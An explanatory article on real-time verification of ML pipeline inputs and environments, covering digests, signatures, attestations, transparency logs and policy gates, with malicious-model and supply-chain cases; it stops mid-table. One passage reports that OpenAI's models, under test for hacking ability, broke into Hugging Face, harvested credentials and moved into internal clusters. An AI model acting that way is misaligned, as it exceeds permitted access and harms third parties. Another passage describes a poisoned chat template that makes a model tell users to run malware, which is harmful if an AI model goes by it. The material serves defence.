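# Real-time verification of pipeline inputs and computing environments in machine learning

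## What a pipeline can check, and whom it does not trust

A machine learning pipeline is a chain of programs that turns raw data into a working model. Each stage reads files from an earlier stage or an outside party and writes new files for the next. These files contain data, program code, settings and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and they often pass between organisations that have no particular reason to trust one another. A stage that receives the wrong file will usually run anyway. Training on a damaged dataset still produces a model, and a model from an impostor still answers questions, so people may not discover the mistake until they are already using the result.

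Real-time verification checks a pipeline's inputs, and the machines that process them, at the moment of use. Most of its tools come from software security. Models are harder to verify than other software because a buyer cannot easily inspect them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that AI failures are often subtle and that training data and pipelines are mostly hidden from the model's users.

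### A running example

Suppose a company wants a language model to draft replies to its customers. Instead of training one from scratch, it downloads a model that another developer has published on a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models and datasets (Hugging Face is the best known). It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further, here on years of its own support tickets. The company owns an ordinary server and rents graphics processors (GPUs) from a hosting provider for the heavy computation. Its pipeline has four stages.

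| Stage | Reads | Writes | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | `tickets-raw`, `clean.py` | `tickets-clean` | own server |
| Fine-tune | `tickets-clean`, `base-model`, `train.py`, `train.yaml` | `tuned-model` | rented GPUs |
| Evaluate | `tuned-model`, `test-set`, `eval.py` | `eval-report` | own server |
| Serve | `tuned-model`, `eval-report` | replies to customers | rented GPUs |

An artifact is anything that a stage reads or writes, and an operation is one run of a stage. `base-model` is a folder containing several large files of weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. New tickets arrive every week, so `tickets-raw` keeps growing and the company repeats the whole sequence each month. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses the same division into data processing, training, evaluation and deployment for its system,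 which records a model's history from end to end.

### Digests, expected values and signatures

A cryptographic hash function computes a fixed-length number, called the digest, from a file of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 gives 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is a one-line settings file or 100 gigabytes of weights. The same bytes always give the same digest, but changing one bit of `base-model` gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one. Finding any two different files with the same digest by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

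A digest can therefore stand in for the file. If the team recorded the digest of `base-model` when it approved the model, the fine-tuning stage can hash its own copy and start only if the two digests match. The digest recorded in advance is the expected value, which Spoczynski and colleagues call a golden value and other writers call a reference value. The check depends on getting this value from a trustworthy source. A digest printed on the same web page as the download will catch a broken transfer, but an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the digest too. A digest also identifies only the exact bytes of a file, so if the prepare stage writes the same tickets in a different order, the digest changes, even though most people would say the data had not.

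Digital signatures help users get the expected digest from the publisher. The publisher keeps a private key and shares a matching public key. It uses the private key and the file's digest to compute a signature, a short code that nobody without the private key can produce. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. Since a model consists of many files, CoSAI recommends a signed manifest, which lists a digest for each file under a single signature. The user checks the signature, recomputes each digest from the files on disk, and accepts the model only if all of them match the list. Someone who needs only some of the files can check just those. The user then has to find the right public key once, instead of finding a trustworthy source for every new digest. The user also relies on the publisher to keep the private key secret, because anyone who steals it can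 sign anything.

### Trusted execution environments

Hashing works on files that do not change, but a program's state changes as it runs. On a rented machine, the hosting provider's administrators can normally read the program's memory or replace the program.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes much of that power away. It is an area of memory that the processor isolates so that neither the machine's operator nor its operating system can read or alter the contents by software. Intel's SGX isolates a single process, and its TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hardware also hashes the code it loads into the area and can sign the result with a key that the operator cannot extract. The signature identifies the code, and the code has to hash and report the inputs. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe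 a TEE more loosely as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Checking such a statement from a distance is called remote attestation, which a later section covers.

The company still has to trust the maker of the chip. Spoczynski and colleagues also say their system does not defend against physical attacks on the hardware or against side channels, which leak information through such things as timing.

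### Four different questions

With these tools, the company can ask four questions about an artifact: whether it has the right bytes, whether the right party produced it, whether the stated process produced it, and whether it is any good. These questions are easy to confuse, and a "verified" badge on a download page seldom makes clear which of them has been answered.

CoSAI sorts signed claims in a similar way. An integrity claim ties a digest to the identity of whoever makes the claim, a provenance claim adds the process and its inputs, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. The user first decides whether to trust the identity and only then checks the signature. An integrity claim thus covers both the bytes and the party, but in practice an intact file can easily come from an impostor. In May 2026 a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face.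 According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it imitated the name of a genuine OpenAI release, copied that release's description almost word for word and included a script that fetched password-stealing software on Windows machines. Everyone who downloaded it received exactly the bytes that the impostor had uploaded. Popularity was no guide either. According to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the fake reached first place among trending repositories within 18 hours, with over 240,000 downloads and 667 likes, most of the likes from automated accounts.

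A file can also carry a valid signature and still not be what its signer says it is. Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy, in which a third party has rounded the weights to fewer bits to save memory. The original developer's signature doesn't cover this copy. The third party can sign it, but Liu and Tsai argue that this proves only who holds the key, since someone who has planted a backdoor can also produce a valid signature. They were able to assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common file format for quantized models. None recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to recompute the published file bit for bit from the record. This result is about disclosure and doesn't show that the files are bad. In a test of four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings missing from the published descriptions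 and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

A faithful process also does not guarantee a sound result. If someone tampers with the weights before quantization, correct quantization carries the damage over, and recomputing it reveals no discrepancy. Liu and Tsai state that their method cannot detect this case. CoSAI likewise acknowledges that signing does not assure performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can, however, sign a test result so that others know who vouches for it. In the running example, `eval-report` has this role, and it is about as reliable as `test-set`.

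### Who may go wrong

The company has reason to doubt everything that handles an artifact between the developer's disk and its own. The hub may deliver a different file from the one the developer uploaded or, as Spoczynski and colleagues describe, pair a model with another model's signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats networks, storage systems, build systems and outside services that convert or optimise models as untrusted. Once a tampered model is in the local cache, later loads can run the attacker's code without a network connection, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026).

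The hosting provider controls the machine while the job runs, so it could poison `tickets-clean` as the job reads it. Spoczynski and colleagues also worry that a provider might save money by shortening or skipping parts of the training it has agreed to do, or by answering customers with a smaller model than the one they pay for.

A producer can also misdescribe an artifact and still give it a genuine signature. A developer may leave a dataset out of the list of sources to evade a regulation, or hide a weakness to exploit later. A Russian-language news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), covers a scan by the security specialist Düzgün of 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers appended a Windows program to the end of a GGUF file,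 after the weights, in a part that the software that runs models does not read. They also altered the chat template, the text that determines how a user's messages reach the model, so that each answer began with a command to extract and start the program. A computer was infected only if the user ran that command, and the model's answers were otherwise normal. Trying a model out is therefore a weak test of whether its file is clean. Comparing the file's digest with that of a trusted copy, where one exists, would show that the file had been changed.

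An intruder can turn any of these parties into a threat. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* observes that someone who hijacks a respected maintainer's account can upload a modified model to the genuine repository, where it inherits the existing reputation, badges and download counts. Users who fetch the newest version will get the modified model unless they have pinned an expected value.

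The last on the list is a colleague who makes an honest mistake, such as overwriting `tickets-clean` with last month's version or pointing the evaluate stage at the wrong folder. Working teams probably meet this case most often, and digests handle it well because the comparison fails whether the change was accidental or deliberate.

Verification still requires some trust. Spoczynski and colleagues trust the people who check the evidence, the model's users and the service that stores the golden values, and they assume that the hardware and cryptography work as designed. The company mainly has to trust whoever approves the expected values and the machine that makes the comparison. An intruder who controls either can make any input or environment pass the check.

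### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A company can check what a hub delivers without thinking the hub is dishonest. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the machines that process uploads. The intruder then collected credentials from there and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI (2026) stated five days later that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. The intruder got in because the processing machine, itself a pipeline stage, acted on an input that it should not have trusted.

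Hugging Face wrote that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the demonstration apps on its site), and that it had verified its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of its software) as clean. Its later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, states that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. According to the same timeline, the intruder also moved towards the company's source-control systems. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that such findings cover only what the investigators examined, and that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder never had write access.

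There is no public evidence that a hosted model changed, and users must rely mainly on Hugging Face's own investigation. A team that had recorded the digest of `base-model` in June could check for itself by downloading the model again and comparing its hash with the recorded digest.

### Before use or afterwards

The timeline that Schneier quotes puts the intruder's activity between July 9 and July 13. A company that loaded a model from the hub on July 10 and relied on the hub's investigators would have waited six days for any news. By then it could have fine-tuned the model, passed its evaluation and begun answering customers. If the file had been bad, the company would have had to discard `tuned-model` and `eval-report` and pay for the GPUs again. Comparing the file with a sound expected value before loading it would have stopped the operation.

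The difference is greater when an artifact contains code. Some models include their own program files, which can run when the model loads if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. If that code steals passwords, a later audit cannot undo the theft.

CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it from disk into memory. The artifact may still change between the check and its use, an interval known as the check-to-use gap. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes how an attacker with access to memory could alter weights after the processor has checked them and before the GPU uses them. The system in *Sentry* (2025) narrows the gap by authenticating artifacts while they load into GPU memory.

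A check before use can draw only on what somebody already knows, while a later audit can also use what has been discovered since. Suppose that the developer of `base-model` discovers in September that a thief has had its signing key since June. Every check over the summer passed. To find out which operations read the affected files, the company now needs signed stage records, which list what each operation read, ran and wrote. The company can use the evidence in the table below for both checks and audits, provided that it collects the evidence as the pipeline runs.

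| Question | Evidence that answers it | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the right bytes? | A digest equal to an expected value from a trusted source | `base-model` matches the digest that the team approved |
| Did the right party produce them? | A valid signature under a public key already tied to that party | The developer's signature on the manifest of `base-model` |
| Did the stated process produce them? | A signed stage record, backed by remote attestation or by recomputing the output | A record that `train.py` made `tuned-model` from `tickets-clean` and `base-model` |
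| Are they any good? | Tests and inspection; a signature shows only who vouches for the result | The scores in `eval-report` |

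## Signed records that link one stage to the next

A digest can show that `tuned-model` reached the serving stage intact, but not how the fine-tuning stage made it. That information has to come from whoever ran the stage, in a signed stage record. Software engineers call such a record an attestation, or provenance when it describes how a file was made. They designed most existing formats for software builds, in which a service runs a command on source code to produce a package. Training fits the same pattern, with data and weights among the inputs.

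### What a record contains

The company might keep the record below for one run of its fine-tuning stage. It combines two specifications. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* ties a claim to particular files, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, supplies the fields that describe the run. In this example, digests have four characters instead of 64, and plain names replace the real format's web-style identifiers.

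```
{
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "payload": {
    "subject": [
      {"name": "tuned-model", "digest": {"sha256": "c41f"}}
    ],
    "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
    "predicate": {
      "buildDefinition": {
        "buildType": "fine-tuning job v1",
        "externalParameters": {
          "command": "python train.py --config train.yaml"
        },
        "resolvedDependencies": [
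          {"name": "tickets-clean",  "digest": {"sha256": "7be2"}},
          {"name": "base-model",     "digest": {"sha256": "19d0"}},
          {"name": "train.py",       "digest": {"sha256": "a833"}},
          {"name": "train.yaml",     "digest": {"sha256": "0f6c"}},
          {"name": "record-prepare", "digest": {"sha256": "e5a8"}}
        ]
      },
      "runDetails": {
        "builder": {"id": "hosting provider, training service"},
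        "metadata": {
          "invocationId": "job-2291",
          "startedOn": "2026-09-01T02:00:00Z",
          "finishedOn": "2026-09-01T09:40:00Z"
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "signatures": [{"keyid": "provider-key-4", "sig": "MEUC..."}]
}
```

The outermost layer is an envelope that holds the message and its signature. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* describes the payload as encoded in Base64, which represents bytes as ordinary characters. The signer and the verifier then work on identical bytes and do not need to agree on spaces and line breaks.

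| Field | What it holds | How far a reader can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The digest of each output | The digest decides which file the record describes; the name is a label |
| `externalParameters` | The command and settings that the customer chose | The customer could have chosen anything, so the reader must compare them with what was expected |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The inputs and their digests | The list may be incomplete |
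| `builder` | The service that ran the job and filled in the record | The reader must already trust this service |
| `metadata` | A job number and the start and end times | Optional, and taken from the builder's own clock |
| `signatures` | A signature over the whole payload | It shows which key signed |

In SLSA, the builder's name represents everything that a reader has to trust to carry out the run and record it faithfully, including the hardware and the people who operate the service. A reader must also check that the signing key belongs to the named builder, because otherwise any trusted service could sign records in another's name.

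`base-model` and `tuned-model` are folders, so a single digest has to cover many files. CoSAI suggests computing one root hash over the model's manifest. It also recommends signing the model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication.

A record may contain several digests of one file, made with different hash functions. In-toto's rules require only one of them to match. A verifier that still accepts a broken hash function could therefore accept a forged file, even if the file doesn't match the record's SHA-256 digest.

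### Formats made for other purposes

An in-toto statement is designed to hold claims about any aspect of how a piece of software was produced. The content of each claim goes in a separate part called the predicate. SLSA provenance is one such predicate. It is meant to let users check that a package came from the expected source and build service, and to let others rebuild it. *Demo 3*, a draft tutorial on storing models in container registries, applies this approach to training, using a tool called Tekton Chains to sign the model that a small pipeline produces and attach an attestation of the steps.

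SLSA provenance has no standard field for a random seed, GPU type or dataset licence. A team can add fields, but under SLSA, verifiers should ignore most fields they do not recognise. The exception is `externalParameters`, where verifiers should reject anything unexpected, so a seed that must not change belongs there.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed its manifest for photographs, video and audio. The manifest is usually embedded in the media file and carries signed statements about who made the file, with what tool and from which earlier files. C2PA calls these earlier files ingredients, and a dataset could be an ingredient of a model just as a photograph is an ingredient of a collage. CoSAI mentions C2PA as a possible container for a model's list of digests, but considers it more elaborate than a model signature needs. The later section on complete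 systems covers Atlas, which uses C2PA.

Many machine learning teams already keep detailed but unsigned records. MLflow, an experiment tracker, stores each run's settings, scores and output files so that researchers can compare runs. OpenLineage is a standard for messages that record when a data job started and finished and which datasets it read and wrote. Both are better than a signed record for finding out why a model's accuracy fell, but anyone with write access to the database can usually change an old entry.

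| Format | Made for | What it leaves out for machine learning | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto statement | Tying any claim to exact files | All details of the run, which the predicate must supply | Yes |
| SLSA provenance | Tracing a package to its source and build service | Standard fields for seeds, hardware, scores and data licences | Yes |
| C2PA manifest | Showing the origin and editing of media | A standard account of a training command and its settings | Yes |
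| MLflow run | Comparing experiments | Proof that nobody edited the entry later | No |
| OpenLineage event | Following data through a series of jobs | The same proof; datasets go by name, and a digest is optional | No |

A team can use both kinds of record. At the end of a run, it can export the MLflow entry, hash the export and put the digest in the signed record, where SLSA has a `byproducts` field for logs and similar files. If somebody later edits the entry, the hash of a fresh export will no longer match the signed digest, but a match does not prove that the original entry was accurate.

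Practice lags behind these formats. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF Model Signing format (described in a later section). These signatures cover a model's files. Support for signed records of how a model was made was still only planned when CoSAI's paper appeared.

### How records form a chain

The digest of `tickets-clean` is an output in the prepare stage's record and an input in the fine-tuning record, so it already links the two. But whoever holds the prepare stage's key can later write another record for the same `tickets-clean`, with a different list of sources, and it will match the fine-tuning record just as well. The `record-prepare` entry in the example closes this loophole because it is the digest of the prepare stage's entire signed record, and so identifies the exact record the fine-tuning stage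 received.

CoSAI calls this signature chaining and places it at the middle of three maturity levels, above signing files alone and below detailed records that feed automatic policies. In the chain below, R1, R2 and R3 are the records of the prepare, fine-tune and evaluate stages, and H is the hash function.

1. The prepare stage writes `tickets-clean` and signs R1, which lists its inputs and output.
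2. The fine-tuning stage receives both, computes H(R1) and includes it among the inputs in R2.
3. The evaluate stage includes H(R2) in R3 in the same way.
4. A verifier starts from R3 and checks its signature. It then hashes its copy of R2, compares the result with the digest in R3, and repeats the procedure for R1.

Suppose that in November someone deletes an entry from R1 to hide that the data included messages from customers who had refused permission. The signature on R1 no longer matches. If the culprit has the prepare stage's key, they can sign the altered R1, but its hash will differ from the H(R1) in R2. Changing R2 to match would break the hosting provider's signature. If the culprit also had the provider's key, they could sign the new R2, but it would not match R3. The forgery therefore requires the keys of every later stage too, and anyone who had kept a copy of the old R3 could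 still expose it.

A broken link shows that this R1 is not the one that the fine-tuning stage received. It can't restore the original, so the company has to keep its records for as long as it may need them. Editing R1 breaks the chain even when the edit corrects an error, so it is safer to leave R1 unchanged and issue a new signed record that refers to it.

Customers may want assurance without seeing the whole chain of records, and the company may not want to show it. SLSA has a separate format for this, the verification summary, in which a trusted party states that it checked an artifact against a named policy. The summary can list the digest of every record the party examined. Its readers depend on that party, and the format does not protect them if an intruder takes over the party's systems.

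The inputs at the start of a chain may also lack signed records. The developer of `base-model` may never have published a record of its training, and the customers who write the support tickets don't sign them. A company that holds all the keys can also quickly rewrite its entire chain, with every signature and digest correct. Outsiders can detect this only if someone beyond the company's control has kept some record of the original.

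### The Merkle tree behind a transparency log

A transparency log keeps that trace. It is a shared list to which an operator adds new records, and it lets others detect any change to the old ones. The operator regularly signs and publishes a single hash, the root, which depends on every record in the list. The operator computes the root with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains.

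For example, a log might have eight entries, with the fine-tuning record sixth. The operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12. The operator does the same for the other pairs and at each higher level.

```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
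      h12       h34          h56       h78
      / \       / \          / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

To prove that the fine-tuning record is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The verifier, who has the record and the signed root, makes four calculations, in which "+" means joining end to end.

1. h6 = H(fine-tuning record)
2. h56 = H(h5 + h6)
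3. h5678 = H(h56 + h78)
4. root = H(h1234 + h5678)

If the last result equals the published root, the record is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. Someone who wanted to pass off a different record as the sixth entry would need to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible for SHA-256. The verifier never sees the other seven records. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. (Real logs put one marker byte before an entry and another before a joined pair, so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as a record.)

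The tree also lets people check that the log has only gained entries, with none changed or removed. Suppose the log grows from eight entries to twelve. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to the top hash of the four new entries. Anyone who kept the old root needs only that top hash to confirm that the first eight entries are unchanged.

A signature alone does not reliably show when it was made or what else the same key has signed. The log adds a time and a public history of entries. A thief who signs a false record with the hosting provider's key must either enter it in the log, where the provider can notice it, or present it without an inclusion proof, in which case a careful verifier will reject it. The company also can no longer replace R1 without leaving the old version visible. The log's operator does not check whether records are true. A dishonest operator could also show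 different roots to different people, so independent monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

### Sigstore and short-lived keys

Sigstore is a public service that combines such logs with signing keys that last only minutes, which limits the damage from a stolen key. The Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python programmers get their libraries, builds its attestations on Sigstore. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains the procedure for a package built on GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for code stored on GitHub.

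1. GitHub gives the running job an identity token, a short signed statement that identifies the code repository and the workflow (the file that defines the job).
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to the identity.
3. The job signs its attestation and discards the private key.
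4. Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, records the event.

When a user checks the package a month later, the certificate has long expired, but the log entry shows that the signature was made during the minutes when it was valid. Another log lists every certificate that Fulcio issues, which helps outsiders notice if Fulcio issues one without a proper token. PyPI requires inclusion proofs from both logs before it treats an attestation as verified. The attestation is an in-toto statement. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), it binds the package's name and digest to the place that produced the package.

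Anyone can see in a public log which identity signed and when. A company that fine-tunes models on private data might prefer to run its own log, but outsiders then have reason to trust that log only if an independent party keeps copies of its roots.

### What a valid record does not show

PyPI reminds its users that a valid signature proves only that the signer had access to an identity. Several kinds of error can go undetected even when a record is valid.

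The record may be genuine but old. If someone substitutes August's `tuned-model` and its valid record for September's, the old model will pass any check limited to the signature and digest. The record may also omit an input. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at its highest current level for build services.

The source itself may be malicious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a September attack on a package in npm, the main JavaScript registry. The attacker used a maintainer's account to add harmful code to the repository and rewrote the release workflow so it could publish the package unattended. The resulting attestation is still in Sigstore's log and correctly records the attacker's change as the source.

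A name can also pass to a new owner. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that npm identified approved repositories by name rather than by the permanent number GitHub assigns to each one. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package with valid attestations. GitHub says it has fixed the flaw, and nobody knows whether anyone exploited it. A stage record is safer when it identifies its builder by something nobody else can later acquire.

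Often nobody checks the evidence. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers would notice a compromised repository adding malicious code to legitimate packages. Only two verified every package they downloaded.

### The Ultralytics compromise

Ultralytics is a widely used Python package for computer vision. In December 2024 an attacker caused its own release process to build and publish malicious versions. GitHub Actions keeps a cache of files from earlier jobs so that later jobs don't have to fetch or build them again. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker tampered with the cache that the build used, and the malicious code entered the package from there.

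Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) dates the first bad version, 8.3.41, to the evening of December 4. It stayed available for about 12 hours. Another, 8.3.42, followed on December 5 and was available for an hour. Gooding's *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (2024) recounts that users raised the alarm. Some noticed that the published package differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported processors running at 100%.

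The attestations for these versions were valid and accurate, because the legitimate workflow in the legitimate repository had published those exact bytes. PyPI's basic attestation identifies only the publisher, but a fuller record like the example above could also have failed to reveal the tampering. SLSA provenance does not directly capture a build's exchanges with a cache and relies on the builder to keep them harmless. The specification advises listing anything from a cache that influences how the build is defined, but nothing would have prompted a builder to do so if it had not detected the tampering.

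The attestations and the Sigstore log showed investigators that the first two versions had come through the normal workflow, so they could concentrate on the source code and the build. On December 7 the attacker published two more versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, using an old PyPI password token that the project had never revoked. These had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository. PyPI observed that installation tools could catch this kind of release once they recorded where a package's files were expected to come from. By November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026), PyPI's website was warning users when a project stopped providing attestations or released from a different repository or workflow. That warning would have applied to the December 7 versions but not to the first two.

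The same weakness caused more damage in May 2026. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers poisoned a cache used by TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and read the release job's identity token from memory. They used the token to publish 84 malicious package files with valid attestations, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Checking the builder's identity would not have caught the malicious files, because their attestations listed the expected builder.

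SLSA attributes the failure to the build service. npm's attestations met Build Level 2, which requires a hosted service and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate jobs, so that one job cannot plant files in another's cache and no job can reach the key that signs its record. SLSA argues that this isolation would have stopped the attack. Isolation would not have stopped an attacker who changed the source code openly. SLSA also notes that both jobs that published the malicious files had ended with the status "failure", so an alert on releases from failed jobs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

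The hosting provider in the running example faces the same design choice, and it should sign records from a separate service that the training job cannot access. If `train.py` and the libraries it loads can reach `provider-key-4`, any malicious code in them can sign any record. The provider should also keep each customer's cached files separate, because a training job that reuses processed tickets from an earlier run may train on data that its record doesn't list.

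## Deciding whether an operation may start

A signed record has no effect unless a program, called the gate, can read it and refuse to run the next stage. The gate runs just before an operation, compares what has arrived with a policy, and either starts the operation or blocks it. The policy is a signed file in which the company states what each stage may receive, who may have produced it and how old it may be.

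### The gate as an algorithm

The pseudocode below would work for any stage of the running example. Each `require` line stops the operation if its condition is false. The gate fails closed, so the line also stops the operation if the gate cannot test the condition, perhaps because a file is missing or a server does not respond.

```
GATE(stage, run)
    policy = the company's current policy
    require: an approver's signature on the policy is valid
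    require: the policy has not expired

    for each input that the policy lists for this stage:
        found = H(input as received)

        if the policy gives an expected value:
            require: found = expected value

        if the policy names a source stage:
            record = the source stage's signed record
            require: signature is valid under a key listed for that stage
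            require: record.stage   = source stage
            require: record.command = expected command
            require: record.outputs[input] = found
            require: record.run     = run
            require: now <= record.finished + maximum age
            require: record.status  = success

    require: nothing else has arrived
    start the operation
```

The policy gives expected values for `base-model`, `train.py` and `train.yaml`, which stay the same until someone approves a new version. `tickets-clean` changes every month, so nobody can write its digest into the policy in advance. The policy names the prepare stage instead, and the gate takes the digest from that stage's signed record.

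The gate checks the signature before it relies on anything else in the record, because anyone could have written an unsigned record. SLSA's *Build*, a guide to checking provenance, also starts with the signature. The verifier then confirms that the record describes this file and looks up how far it trusts the builder. The verifier sets that level of trust itself, so it may treat a builder that claims Level 3 as Level 2.

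A command that changes with every run is hard to compare with an expected one. SLSA suggests keeping the changing part in a file in the source repository. The company already does this with its training settings. The command is always `python train.py --config train.yaml`, and any change goes into `train.yaml`, which has its own digest.

After the gate approves the inputs, the operation must read the same copies that the gate hashed. Otherwise, someone could replace the files between the check and their use. The gate can also pass its digests to the service that writes the stage record, so that the record lists the files the gate checked.

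### One hand-over accepted and one refused

Suppose the prepare stage finishes at 23:10 on August 31 and passes `tickets-clean` to the fine-tuning stage with its record, R1. The policy accepts the prepare stage's records for seven days. The gate runs at 01:55 on September 1 and finds nothing wrong.

Suppose a colleague restored a backup overnight, which put last month's `tickets-clean` and last month's R1 back in the folder. Both are genuine, and they match.

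| Check | September's hand-over | Restored backup |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, under the prepare stage's key | Valid, under the same key |
| Source stage and command | `prepare`, `python clean.py` | The same |
| Digest | File 7be2, record 7be2 | File 93ab, record 93ab |
| Run | 2026-09, as expected | 2026-08, so the gate stops |
| Age | 2 hours 45 minutes | 31 days, which would also fail |
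| Decision | Start | Stop |

A gate that compared only signatures and digests would have let the old tickets through, and the company would have used more than seven hours of GPU time on them. If the colleague had restored the data without its record, the digests would have differed and the gate would have stopped at that check. Comparing runs works only if the prepare stage writes the run's name into its record. In SLSA provenance, the name belongs in `externalParameters`.

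### How an in-toto layout expresses the policy

*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) provides a ready-made policy format, called a layout, that was designed for software releases. The project owner signs the layout, which lists the steps of the process, the public keys that may sign for each step, and rules about the files each step may use (its "materials") and create (its "products"). The company's entry for the fine-tuning stage might look like this.

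```
{
  "name": "fine-tune",
  "pubkeys": ["provider-key-4"],
  "threshold": 1,
  "expected_command": "python train.py --config train.yaml",
  "expected_materials": [
    ["MATCH", "tickets-clean", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "prepare"],
    ["MATCH", "base-model",    "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "approve"],
    ["MATCH", "train.*",       "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "approve"],
    ["DISALLOW", "*"]
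  ],
  "expected_products": [
    ["CREATE", "tuned-model"],
    ["DISALLOW", "*"]
  ]
}
```

Only `provider-key-4` may sign this stage's record. A higher threshold would require several permitted signers to carry out the step separately and report the same results, so a thief would need several keys.

The `MATCH` rules compare one step's inputs with another step's outputs. For each input whose name fits the pattern, the verifier looks for a file of that name among the other step's recorded outputs, and it fails if the file is absent or has a different digest. The rules can't specify a digest in advance, but the company can work around this by adding a step, here called `approve`, in which a reviewer signs a record listing the approved copies of `base-model`, `train.py` and `train.yaml` as the step's products.

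In the algorithm that Torres-Arias and colleagues give, a `MATCH` rule succeeds if no file fits its pattern, so a record that left out `tickets-clean` would pass. A complete layout therefore also needs a `REQUIRE` rule for each input. It needs the final `DISALLOW` rule because in-toto accepts any file that no rule forbids. Even that rule covers only the files in the record, and according to in-toto's *Getting started*, the recording tool lists only the files that its user passes to it. The *Layout Creation Example* from in-toto notes that a command different from the expected one generally produces a warning and not a failure, so a company that cares about the command has to compare the two itself.

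Torres-Arias and colleagues meant the user to run the verification when installing the finished product. The verifier checks every step in the layout and fails if any step has too few signed records. If the company ran it with a layout for all four stages before fine-tuning, it would always fail, because the later stages would not have produced records yet. The company needs a shorter layout for each hand-over, covering only the steps that should already have happened.

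### Gates inside a build

A guest post on SLSA's website describes a demonstration project that checks its records before and during a build as well as at the end. It uses AMPEL, an open-source policy engine that tests signed records against written rules. The project builds a small tool that attests whether software was built on a Friday. The project is a joke, but the tool and its release process both work.

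1. Before any other step, AMPEL checks a signed summary showing that the source code came from a repository with the required protections.
2. It then checks that the container image with the compiler came from the expected build service.
3. Just before the build, it checks that a list of the software's components exists, that the tests passed and that there are no exploitable known vulnerabilities. If any check fails, the workflow stops and builds nothing.
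4. Before release, it checks the finished programs and issues a signed summary for each one.

A training pipeline could place its gates in the same way, with data checks in place of the vulnerability scan. A gate also depends on what earlier stages record. In the demonstration, the image's record doesn't include the exact source version used to build it, so the project has switched off the check that would have compared that version.

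### When a test result is valid for a release

The gate for the serve stage must instead check whether `eval-report` still applies to the model the company is about to release. Rerunning every test after every small change uses a lot of resources, so teams reuse earlier results. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) defines when an earlier result may replace a new one.

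A control is a test that might measure fairness, look for security holes or, as in the running example, score the model's replies. Each control produces a signed record of its result. A candidate is a proposed release, including its files, its intended use and the policy under which the team built it. A record q for control k is valid at time t if it meets all six conditions below. The symbols are slightly simpler than in the paper.

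| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised signature | The signature on q is valid under a key in S(k) | A signer that the policy permits for this control signed the record |
| Matching contract | q.contract = H(C(k)) | The policy's rules for this control have not changed since it ran |
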